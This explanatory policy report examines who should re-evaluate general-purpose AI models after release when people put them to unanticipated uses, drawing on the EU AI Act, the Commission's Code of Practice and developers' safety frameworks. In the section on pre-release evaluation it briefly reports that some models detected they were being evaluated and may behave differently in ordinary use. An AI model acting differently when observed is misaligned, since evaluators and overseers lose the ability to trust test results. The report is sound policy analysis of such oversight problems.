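# Re-evaluating general-purpose AI models after release for unanticipated uses

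## What re-evaluation after release is and why general-purpose models raise the question

Re-evaluation after release means assessing an AI model, or a product that contains one, again once people are using it. It can be a single added test or a repeat of the whole risk assessment. The questions of when to do it and who should do it arise mostly with general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks, from writing code to tutoring, and which companies can build into many products. Developers test these models before release for the uses and dangers they anticipate, but people then find other uses for them.

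Voting advice is one such use. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, more and more voters were asking chatbots which party to choose, although nobody had developed them as voting aids. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots and found that the same two parties came out on top in over 56% of cases, while some parties almost never did, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, press release, 2025).

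*Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes how the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It compared the chatbots' answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that match voters to parties through 30 questions. The authority then advised voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to stop their systems from giving it. This was a re-evaluation in the full sense, in which an outsider tested one use of products already on the market.

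Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office. Experts told GAO that general-purpose chatbots are not designed for mental health needs and can be dangerous when people use them this way.

### Models, systems and the parties around them

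The Dutch authority tested AI systems, and the difference between a system and a model matters for almost everything else in this field. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the design that determines how those numbers combine). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. ChatGPT is a system. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, is also a system, since, as the European Commission notes, it will usually have some form of interface and will typically contain a general-purpose model.

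One model can be used in hundreds of systems, each with its own instructions, filters and tools, so a fault may lie in the model or in what somebody has built around it. A re-evaluation that examines the wrong one can miss the fault. Sun and colleagues give an example of each kind of fault. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, but the model may still have contained the data, which disclosures could not remove.

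The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which define the model only by its relation to a system. They argue that this unclear boundary makes it hard to say which company has which duty, and whether a modification changes the model or only the rest of the system.

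Four parties recur in this report, and a hiring product involves all of them. The developer trains and releases the model. The integrator is a software company that uses the model to build an assistant that ranks job applicants. The deployer is an employer that uses the assistant in its own hiring, and the user is the recruiter who operates it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has different names for two of these parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the Act's definitions, under which the developer is the "provider" of the model and the integrator is a "downstream provider". One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it builds ChatGPT on its own model.

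The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a voter who asks a chatbot about political parties. In that case, the chain from developer to user may contain no deployer, and the chatbot's developer may be the only company involved.

### What a pre-release evaluation covers

A blood glucose meter has one purpose, which is to measure the sugar in a drop of blood, and a tester can work out nearly the whole test plan from it. The plan is to compare the meter's readings with a laboratory's, across the range of values that patients have, with its intended users operating it. Much can still go wrong, but there is little doubt about what "working" means. The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI systems. It defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so without a purpose there is, strictly,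 nothing to measure performance against.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, and Boine and Rolnick (2023) describe how this happened in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it tied the safety requirements largely to what a system was for, although GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, had come out in June 2020. Lawmakers began adding provisions for general-purpose systems only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Boine and Rolnick describe the text they were amending as built entirely around end uses. That was the draft, and the final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Boine and Rolnick's point about testing still holds, since a tester who has no purpose to start from has to choose what to test.

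Developers choose their tests mainly by asking what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what serious harm might follow. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, describes a fairly representative set of methods. Its safety chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The methods include question sets with known answers, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model to make it misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Developers who sign the code also promise to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

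Any list of uses to test, however long, is only a sample of the possible uses. Suppose a developer wanted to cover 200 tasks in 50 settings (a school, a clinic, a law office and so on) and in the EU's 24 official languages. That makes 240,000 combinations, and a hundred test questions for each would produce 24 million answers to grade, not counting follow-up questions. Developers don't need to test every combination, because skill in one often carries over to another. But they choose their sample from the uses and dangers they have thought of, and those may differ systematically from what the public goes on to do.

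Even a use that the developer tested before release may turn out differently in practice. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators work mostly in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. The same input can also produce different outputs at different times, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

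### Intended, foreseeable and unanticipated uses

EU law distinguishes between a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as shown in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. How this applies to a chat assistant, whose marketing may invite people to ask it anything, is contested. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense does not imply bad intent. For example, a person who asks an AI office assistant about chest pain is misusing it in the law's terms.

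An unanticipated use is one that the developer neither intended nor tested before release, even if the developer could have foreseen it. In hindsight, for example, it was easy to foresee that people would ask a chatbot how to vote, but a developer that had not intended or tested that use would still have had no evidence of how well its product gave voting advice.

Unanticipated uses are often harmless and sometimes good. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots can usefully explain political terms to voters. Participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards, though feeling better informed is weaker evidence of a benefit than a measured gain in knowledge would be. A re-evaluation may therefore conclude that a use is acceptable, or that part of it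 is (explaining the issues) and the rest is not (picking the party).

### How an assessment goes out of date

An assessment made before release can become unreliable because the model has changed, its use has changed, or people have learned something new.

The simplest reason to re-evaluate a model is that it has changed. The developer may train it further, connect it to a search engine or a payment system, or let it use more computing power on each answer. The old test results then apply to a system that has since changed. The developer normally makes these changes itself and knows when they happen, so it can plan new tests around them.

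A model may need new tests when its use changes, even if the model itself stays the same. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its office assistant, and someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The old tests measured whether Copilot could summarise a document, but the new use calls for a test of whether it treats applicants fairly. Hiring is also one of the uses that make a system "high-risk" under the AI Act and so bring strict duties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which most of those duties apply.

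New knowledge can undermine an assessment even when neither the model nor its use has changed. Someone may devise a better test or discover that an old one measured the wrong thing, or an accident may reveal a danger that was there all along.

Developers who sign the European Commission's code accept several grounds for updating a model's safety report, including further training or new tools, a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, serious incidents and near misses, and advances in testing that cast doubt on earlier results. They also have to record in advance their assumptions about how people would use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. This is sensible because the assessment depends on these stated assumptions, and a new use may make one of them false.

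What follows focuses mainly on changed use because it is the hardest of these causes to handle. A new use has no version number and often no clear start date, since people may adopt it gradually, as voters did with consulting chatbots. The company that trained the model may not know about the new use, and the person who started it may not know that the model was tested. In practice, the causes tend to occur together. GAO describes an example in mental health, where people turned to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, reports then linked the chatbots to cases of self-harm, and some developers responded by adding guardrails. The new use led to new knowledge, which led to a changed product. That product also needs testing, since experts warn that some of the guardrails may not work.

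### Monitoring, triggers and re-evaluation

Monitoring means gathering information after release about how people use a model or system, how it behaves and what effects it has. In the AI Act, "post-market monitoring" covers what providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they can identify any need for corrective or preventive action. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after release, including tests. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding who should do what, because observing and testing are different jobs that often fall to different people.

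The Dutch election shows the difference between an observation and a test. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. This is an observation of stated intentions. It helps establish that the use exists and who is drawn to it, but not whether the advice was any good. To find that out, the data protection authority had to run a test, which meant choosing the inputs, setting a standard of comparison and scoring the answers. A test, however, doesn't show whether people use AI this way, since the authority could have run the same one even if no voter had thought of asking AI for advice.

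The link between the two is a trigger, which is a defined event, date or measurement that obliges someone to re-evaluate. Without one, a company can watch a new use grow for years without having to test it. Suppose a rule had required a test of voting advice once one voter in ten was likely to ask for it. Only the youngest of the three groups in the Amsterdam survey would have passed that mark, so whoever wrote the rule would have had to decide whose use counts. They would also have had to say who must run the test and what should happen if the results were bad.

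Under the European Commission's code, developers set trigger points for lighter tests, for example by time, computing power or how many people have access. They use the results, together with monitoring and incident reports, to decide whether to widen the assessment or run the full process again. In the full process, developers identify and analyse the risks, then decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, developers add protections and start over. Developers need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that still hold.

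### Five positions and four questions

There are five main positions on who should test a model for an unanticipated use, such as voting advice, and when. The first is that whoever gives a model a new purpose should assess it for that purpose. An employer, for example, would have to assess an office assistant before using it to screen CVs. The second is that the developer should reopen its risk assessment when use shifts, because it knows the model best and can change it. The third is that the regulators of medicine, finance and other sectors should judge a model by the work it does in their field. The fourth is that public authorities should order new evaluations or carry them out, as the Dutch authority did. The fifth is that legal liability for harm and voluntary action by companies will lead to most of the testing.

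Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Can developers foresee new uses before release if they look hard enough? Who can see a new use when it appears? What can a new evaluation show, and when is it worth doing? How are duties, information and the power to make changes divided among everyone from the developer to the user?

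## The view that whoever gives a model a new purpose should assess it

Product-safety law already treats a product as new, and requires a new assessment, if somebody changes it so much that the original risk assessment no longer covers it. Supporters of this view want to apply the same rule when somebody gives a general-purpose model a new purpose. The EU's AI Act contains a version of the rule, which *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces to the EU's general guide to product rules.

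### Why the setting matters

The case for the rule rests on the claim that a general-purpose model's risks depend on where and how people use it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* by comparing such models with older, task-specific AI, such as a program that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan. Because that program has only one job, its developers can check its predictions against the known outcomes of past loans, and another evaluator can repeat the test.

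General-purpose language models learn by predicting missing words, which is not itself the work people want from them. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that the scores predict performance on real tasks. Wang and colleagues think they often predict it poorly. The questions seldom resemble the tasks people give the model, and those who build on the model can change its behaviour substantially through further training or just the wording of its instructions.

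Testing the model alone also ignores the setting in which it is used, a mistake that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". Whether a hiring tool treats people unfairly depends partly on the job description, how many applicants the employer interviews and whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. A developer who tests only the model has none of this information.

A made-up example shows how much the setting can matter. Suppose an assistant scores 1,000 job applicants, half of them women. Men average 52 points and women 50, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An employer that interviews the top 500 will see about 270 men and 230 women, while one that interviews only the top 50 will see about 30 men and 20 women. With the same scores, a woman's chance of an interview falls from 85% of a man's to about two-thirds of it, because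 a small difference in averages has a larger effect among the highest scores. Schnurr lists moving a shortlist cut-off among the changes that can alter a hiring tool's risks even when its code and training data stay the same.

Wang and colleagues object to rules aimed at the model for a related reason. The same model can screen tenants, write children's stories and draft contracts. These uses have so little in common that a rule covering all of them has to rely on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those properties are easy to measure but poor guides to most harms. Wang and colleagues also criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. In their view, nobody can judge this well without knowing how people will use the model.

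The argument works better for some harms than for others. Discrimination in hiring comes largely from the combination of model and setting, so testing the model alone can easily miss it. When a model can help someone make a biological weapon, much of the danger comes from the model's capabilities, and the person who chooses that use can't be trusted to assess it. For such cases, Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties where rules on uses are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the benefits outweigh the harms.

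Even if risk depends on context, it also does not follow that whoever picks the context should do the assessing. Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at everyone involved in a use, and they think developers should still bear responsibility because they keep control over core parts of the system. Supporters of the rule need to add a practical argument, that whoever picks the context knows more about the use and is better able to change it. The employer knows which jobs it is filling, and it can move the cut-off, rewrite the instructions, have a person check the list or stop using the assistant. The developer usually knows nothing about these choices and may not know that the employer exists.

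### How the AI Act applies the rule

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends. Article 3(13) separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one. A new use outside these categories does not trigger the rule, however many people adopt it, although the Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add to it.

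Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This applies even if they don't change the code. The new provider must manage the system's risks, document it, make human oversight possible and ensure that it is accurate and robust. They must also complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

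Article 25(2), which lawmakers expanded in July 2026, sets out the original provider's remaining duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, it must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, although Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a separate duty on suppliers would still apply.

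Other provisions cover systems that were high-risk from the start. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. In Schnurr's example, a retailer has a screening tool that its vendor assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. This is probably a substantial modification, and if so the retailer becomes the provider. Under the EU's product guide, it would not need to repeat tests on aspects that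 the change has not affected.

It is harder to tell whether smaller changes require a new assessment. The retailer might extend the tool to every job it advertises or retrain it on the past year's applications, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. The answer depends largely on which uses and changes the first assessment covered. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after release, if the provider determined and assessed them in advance. Providers can therefore assess a system for a wide range of uses and changes at the start, or leave more of the assessment to whoever makes the changes later. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, though he warns that these would add to companies' costs.

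Article 72 also requires an employer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Article 72 does little to help anyone notice a change of purpose, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems. A company that sells an ordinary office assistant has no duty under it to look for customers who have begun using the assistant to rank job applicants. According to Schnurr, the Act also does not appear to oblige those customers to tell the company.

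The classification rules and the provider's duties that depend on them do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. An employer preparing now would have to work without most of them.

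A grace period also exempts high-risk systems that are lawfully on the market before the rules apply, until their design changes significantly. This is hard to reconcile with a rule about purpose, since an employer can give an assistant a new purpose without changing its design.

### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a general chat assistant as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. The Commission would apply this particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

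Excluding a use in the terms of service does not protect a provider whose examples or general presentation promote that use. If a company's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager asking the assistant for the five best candidates, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk. To avoid this, the company would have to describe the limits on use clearly, concretely and consistently in its manual, contracts and advertising.

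This reading seems to conflict with Article 3(13). Under that article, foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose, but under paragraph 12, a use's foreseeability counts towards treating it as intended. The two can be reconciled if the test is whether the provider ruled the use out. A use that the provider could foresee and left open would count as intended, and one that it clearly excluded would count as misuse.

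The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. In it, the Commission says it is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. By early December there was no sign of those guidelines or of a final version of the draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### An employer that ranks applicants with a chat assistant

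Suppose that, once the rules apply, a logistics company pays for a general chat assistant for its office staff. The HR manager pastes in a job description and 80 CVs and asks for a ranked list, and the company soon does this routinely. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, so someone must take on the provider's duties, and who that is depends on how the vendor presented the assistant.

Suppose the vendor sells the assistant for writing and summarising, and the vendor's website, contract and manual all rule out hiring and other high-risk uses. In that case, the assistant was not high-risk when the company bought it. The company changes the assistant's purpose by using it to rank applicants, which makes the company the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The company then has to assess the assistant for that use and monitor it afterwards. The vendor will probably give little help, because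 the statements that kept the assistant out of the high-risk category also release the vendor from its duty to cooperate under Article 25(2).

If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, vendors of general assistants will often have no duty to help those who use the assistants for high-risk purposes. A vendor must clearly exclude high-risk uses to avoid being the provider of a high-risk system, and doing so usually also removes its duty to help anyone who ignores the exclusion. A vendor that described a narrow, harmless purpose and didn't mention high-risk uses would still have that duty.

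If the vendor advertises the assistant for any office task and shows it shortlisting candidates, then on the Commission's reading the assistant was high-risk from the day of its release, and the vendor should have assessed it for hiring. The company has not changed the assistant's purpose, because ranking applicants was already part of it. The vendor remains the provider, and the company is only a deployer, with lighter duties.

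Article 25(1)(c) concerns a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the provider makes that classification, under the supervision of national authorities. If the vendor wrongly treated its assistant as low-risk, the company could still have to argue with a regulator over whether Article 25(1)(c) applies to it.

Many employers will buy a recruiting product instead of improvising one. In 2024 Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, described how the software company SAP might build a recruitment system on another company's model and sell it to the city of Hamburg. SAP would give the model its purpose and so become the provider, and Hamburg would be the deployer. The rule works well here because SAP knows what it is building and can test it before selling it.

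This approach works less well when the use is less clearly defined. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but have an AI assistant summarise CVs or compare skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this is close enough to the hiring decision to make the employer a provider. A low threshold would turn a great many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would mean that nobody had to test whether the summaries leave out some candidates' best qualifications. Use may also change gradually, with staff asking first for summaries, then for comparisons and eventually for a ranked list, although nobody in charge decided to automate recruitment.

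AI agents make this worse. An agent with access to a company's records might sort job applications as one step in a larger task somebody gave it. Article 25(1)(c) applies only if a person or company changed the purpose, and Schnurr considers it ill-suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

### Who sets the purpose

On a competing reading of the Act, the user sets a general assistant's purpose. The assistant has no high-risk purpose until somebody uses it for one, and whoever does so takes on the resulting duties. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, comes close to this view. He thinks a deployer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would likely become its provider if the original system was not classified as high-risk. Zenner likewise describes the client as the party that gives a general-purpose model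 its intended purpose.

The wording of Article 25(1)(c) gives this reading some support. It expressly mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so lawmakers must have expected such systems to exist. Under paragraph 12 they could still exist, but only where the vendor had carefully restricted their use. There is also a practical argument for this reading. Without it, a vendor that left every use open would have to assess its assistant for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and every other use in Annex III, whether or not any customer wanted those uses. Schnurr warns against turning the high-risk duties into general requirements for anyone who supplies AI.

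One objection to this view is that Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention, not the user's. If the user set the purpose, a vendor could also advertise its assistant to recruiters and leave them to assess it. If a thousand employers used the same assistant to rank applicants, each would have to assess it separately, and many would probably not realise that they had to.

The Commission seems to have the better argument when the vendor promoted the use. A company that shows its assistant shortlisting candidates plainly intends people to use it that way. The argument is weaker when the vendor merely didn't rule the use out. An assistant can do thousands of things, so silence about one of them is weak evidence of intention, and a court might well not accept it. The companies that sell general assistants have an obvious interest in the outcome. One of them, Microsoft, was among the members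 of the think tank CERRE that gave support or input to the series containing both of Schnurr's papers. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for their content.

### Whether deployers can do the testing

The usual objection to this approach is that deployers lack the access and skill to test a model. A company that rents an assistant over the internet cannot inspect its parameters or training data, and an HR department is unlikely to employ anyone who has evaluated a language model.

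Many of the most useful tests need only the finished product, which weakens the objection about access. The logistics company could have the assistant rank 200 old applications, then swap men's names for women's and vice versa and repeat the ranking. If the order changes much more than it does when the company repeats the ranking with the original names, the names are affecting the assistant's ranking. The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice in a similar way, using made-up voters and without needing to see inside the models.

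Some tests for bias require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deployers as well as providers may process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be adequate, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

Inside access matters more when a test goes badly. The company may find that the assistant ranks women lower but be unable to find out why, and it cannot retrain the vendor's model. Article 25(2) would give it information and technical access, but only if the vendor had not excluded high-risk uses. Otherwise the company has to hide names from the assistant, rewrite the instructions or go back to having recruiters rank the applicants. These are serious remedies for a hiring tool, but they would be less useful to an organisation that could not easily do without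 the system.

An employer that lacks the skill to assess a system can pay a specialist, or buy a recruiting product that its provider has already assessed. The burden of becoming a provider gives it a good reason to do so. An amending law also lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation. But the same law weakened the Act's training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. That is a problem because the rule relies on employers to recognise when they have changed a system's purpose.

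The rule is least useful where no organisation chose the new use, as when voters asked chatbots which party to support. Nobody would expect a voter to carry out a conformity assessment, so the task falls to the developer unless an outsider does it, as the Dutch authority did.

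## The view that the developer should reopen its risk assessment

Some people think developers should reassess their models for new uses in general, not just for those that no organisation chose, such as voting advice. A developer that learned of an important new use would check whether the conclusions of its pre-release risk assessment still held. If they didn't, it would change or restrict the model.

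### One model in thousands of products

The main argument for this view is that one test by the developer can serve every company that uses the model. Suppose 2,000 companies have built products on the same model, and people start using many of those products for emotional support. If each company spent €50,000 testing how the model responds to someone in a crisis, together they would spend €100 million, mostly on repeating each other's work. The developer could spend €1 million on a much better test and share the results. If it found and fixed a fault in the model, every product that moved to the new version would benefit, including products from companies that would never have tested anything.

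The developer also has more control over the model than anyone else. A company that rents a model over the internet can rewrite its instructions, filter its answers and sometimes train it a little further, but only the developer can retrain it thoroughly or withdraw it. The developer can also test a version without safeguards and read reasoning that users don't see. If an employer finds that its assistant ranks women lower, the employer has to work around the problem, but the developer may be able to find the cause.

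This control is much weaker for models whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone can copy and modify such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A central test also finds only faults in the model itself, and 2,000 products will have different instructions and kinds of users. Developers can partly deal with this by testing the model with the tools and software that customers are likely to add. But the argument for reopening the developer's assessment is stronger for dangers that come mainly from the model's own abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, than for unfairness in hiring.

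### What the EU code requires after release

The European Commission's Code of Practice contains the most detailed version of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which covers only the most advanced models. The AI Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

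In a hypothetical example of the procedure, a developer releases a model in January that writes well in many languages. Most of its customers are programmers and office workers. In May, political consultants in several countries start using it to write a different message for each of several million voters, exploiting what they know of each person's fears. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks the developer must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents.

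Before release, Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, why the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer also has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In this case, it might have written that the risk of manipulation is acceptable partly because few customers work in politics, and that widespread use in election campaigns would undermine this conclusion.

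This list can include only what the developer has thought of. A developer that had never considered political consultants would have no condition about them in its report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must look beyond intended uses, but finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

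Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The code suggests methods such as collecting users' feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers must consider these suggestions but can choose among them. If they run their own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, they must monitor the model inside those products too.

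Measure 1.2 adds lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in its safety framework, which explains how the developer manages these risks across all its models. In this case, the developer might run an automated test every three months to see how often the model agrees to write messages that exploit a voter's fears. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards of scientific rigour. Worrying results can lead to a wider or full assessment.

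Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a material change in use or one of the listed conditions being met. The code defines "use" to include use by people other than the developer, so the consultants' use counts. But the code does not define a "material" change. A large increase in requests for recipes would change how people use the model but would hardly affect an argument about manipulation.

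Such an update requires a full assessment, though here the developer would probably repeat its work on manipulation but not on biological weapons. Even that is a substantial job, because the code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks, and independent evaluators normally have to take part. If the developer concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

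Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. There are three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, such as which tools it can reach) have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
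- For every systemic risk the developer has identified, the model is at least about as safe as another model that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the code.

### Where the code is weak on changes in use

A fixed date is most useful when a developer has not noticed that anything has changed, but the first exemption removes the date in that situation. In the made-up case, the consultants adopt the model in May, and the developer has not altered it since January. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances may all be the same, in which case the developer would not have to produce a new report in July. It would still have to update the report because of the change in use, but only once it had grounds to believe that its justification had failed.

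This exemption can be read more strictly. An appendix to the code lists "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", including the number of users and "inappropriate use" of the model. If these count as affordances, a large change in use would end the exemption. The code is also to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which favours this reading. But the appendix doesn't make clear which items are affordances, so a developer that wanted to avoid a report could argue that use is one of the other risk sources.

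The remaining exemptions matter less. A developer can't treat its model as similarly safe if it foresees a materially different way the harm could occur, and a new use might well create one. The exemption for a model that is about to have a successor lasts less than a month. A bigger problem is that the six-month rule applies only to a developer's most capable models. When the successor arrives, the January model may no longer be one of them, though thousands of products may still run on it.

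Developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, taking into account how people use their models now and how they expect people to use them over the next 12 months. This gives them another chance to notice the consultants. But the review covers the company's procedures, and a developer could find those adequate without retesting any model.

The code also sets a looser deadline for a change in use than for a change in the model. A developer that deliberately changes its model, for example by giving it new tools, must complete the assessment and update the report before it puts the changed version on the market. After a change in use, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Some difference is unavoidable, because a developer can delay its own update but not what the public does with the model. But the code could have set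 an outer limit, as it does for incident reports, which are due within days. Without one, the consultants could send millions of messages before an election while the developer was still working on its assessment.

The most important limit is that this part of the code covers only systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Most new uses of a chatbot carry no such risk, even when they can harm the people involved.

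It is unclear whether voting advice would qualify as a systemic risk. The code mentions democratic processes among the things developers should consider when looking for such risks. But a much weaker model can also recommend the wrong party, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Voting advice also doesn't fit the code's description of harmful manipulation well. That description involves strategically distorting people's beliefs, and a chatbot may favour two parties by accident. A developer could reasonably conclude that the code did not require it to reassess the model. The case is weaker still for treating one employer's use of an assistant to rank applicants as a systemic risk. If any rule covers such uses, it is the one about changes of purpose.

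### Triggers in the companies' own frameworks

Some developers published safety frameworks before the EU code existed, and these have their own triggers for reopening a risk assessment. The triggers depend on computing power, capability, dates, changes in deployment and, to a small extent, use. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so they cover fewer uses than the code does.

Computing power is a convenient trigger for reassessment because a developer can measure it before knowing what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a fuller assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It also set a time limit of six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force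 since July, no longer uses a compute trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal compute thresholds to decide which models it covers. A compute trigger can't reveal a new use of a finished model, because the computing power that went into training stays the same however people use the model.

Capability triggers are central to all three companies' frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers work well for new models, but for a released model they help mainly when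 somebody discovers that it can do more than the developer thought.

Such a trigger can also expose problems in the framework itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to show how the company meets California law and the EU code.

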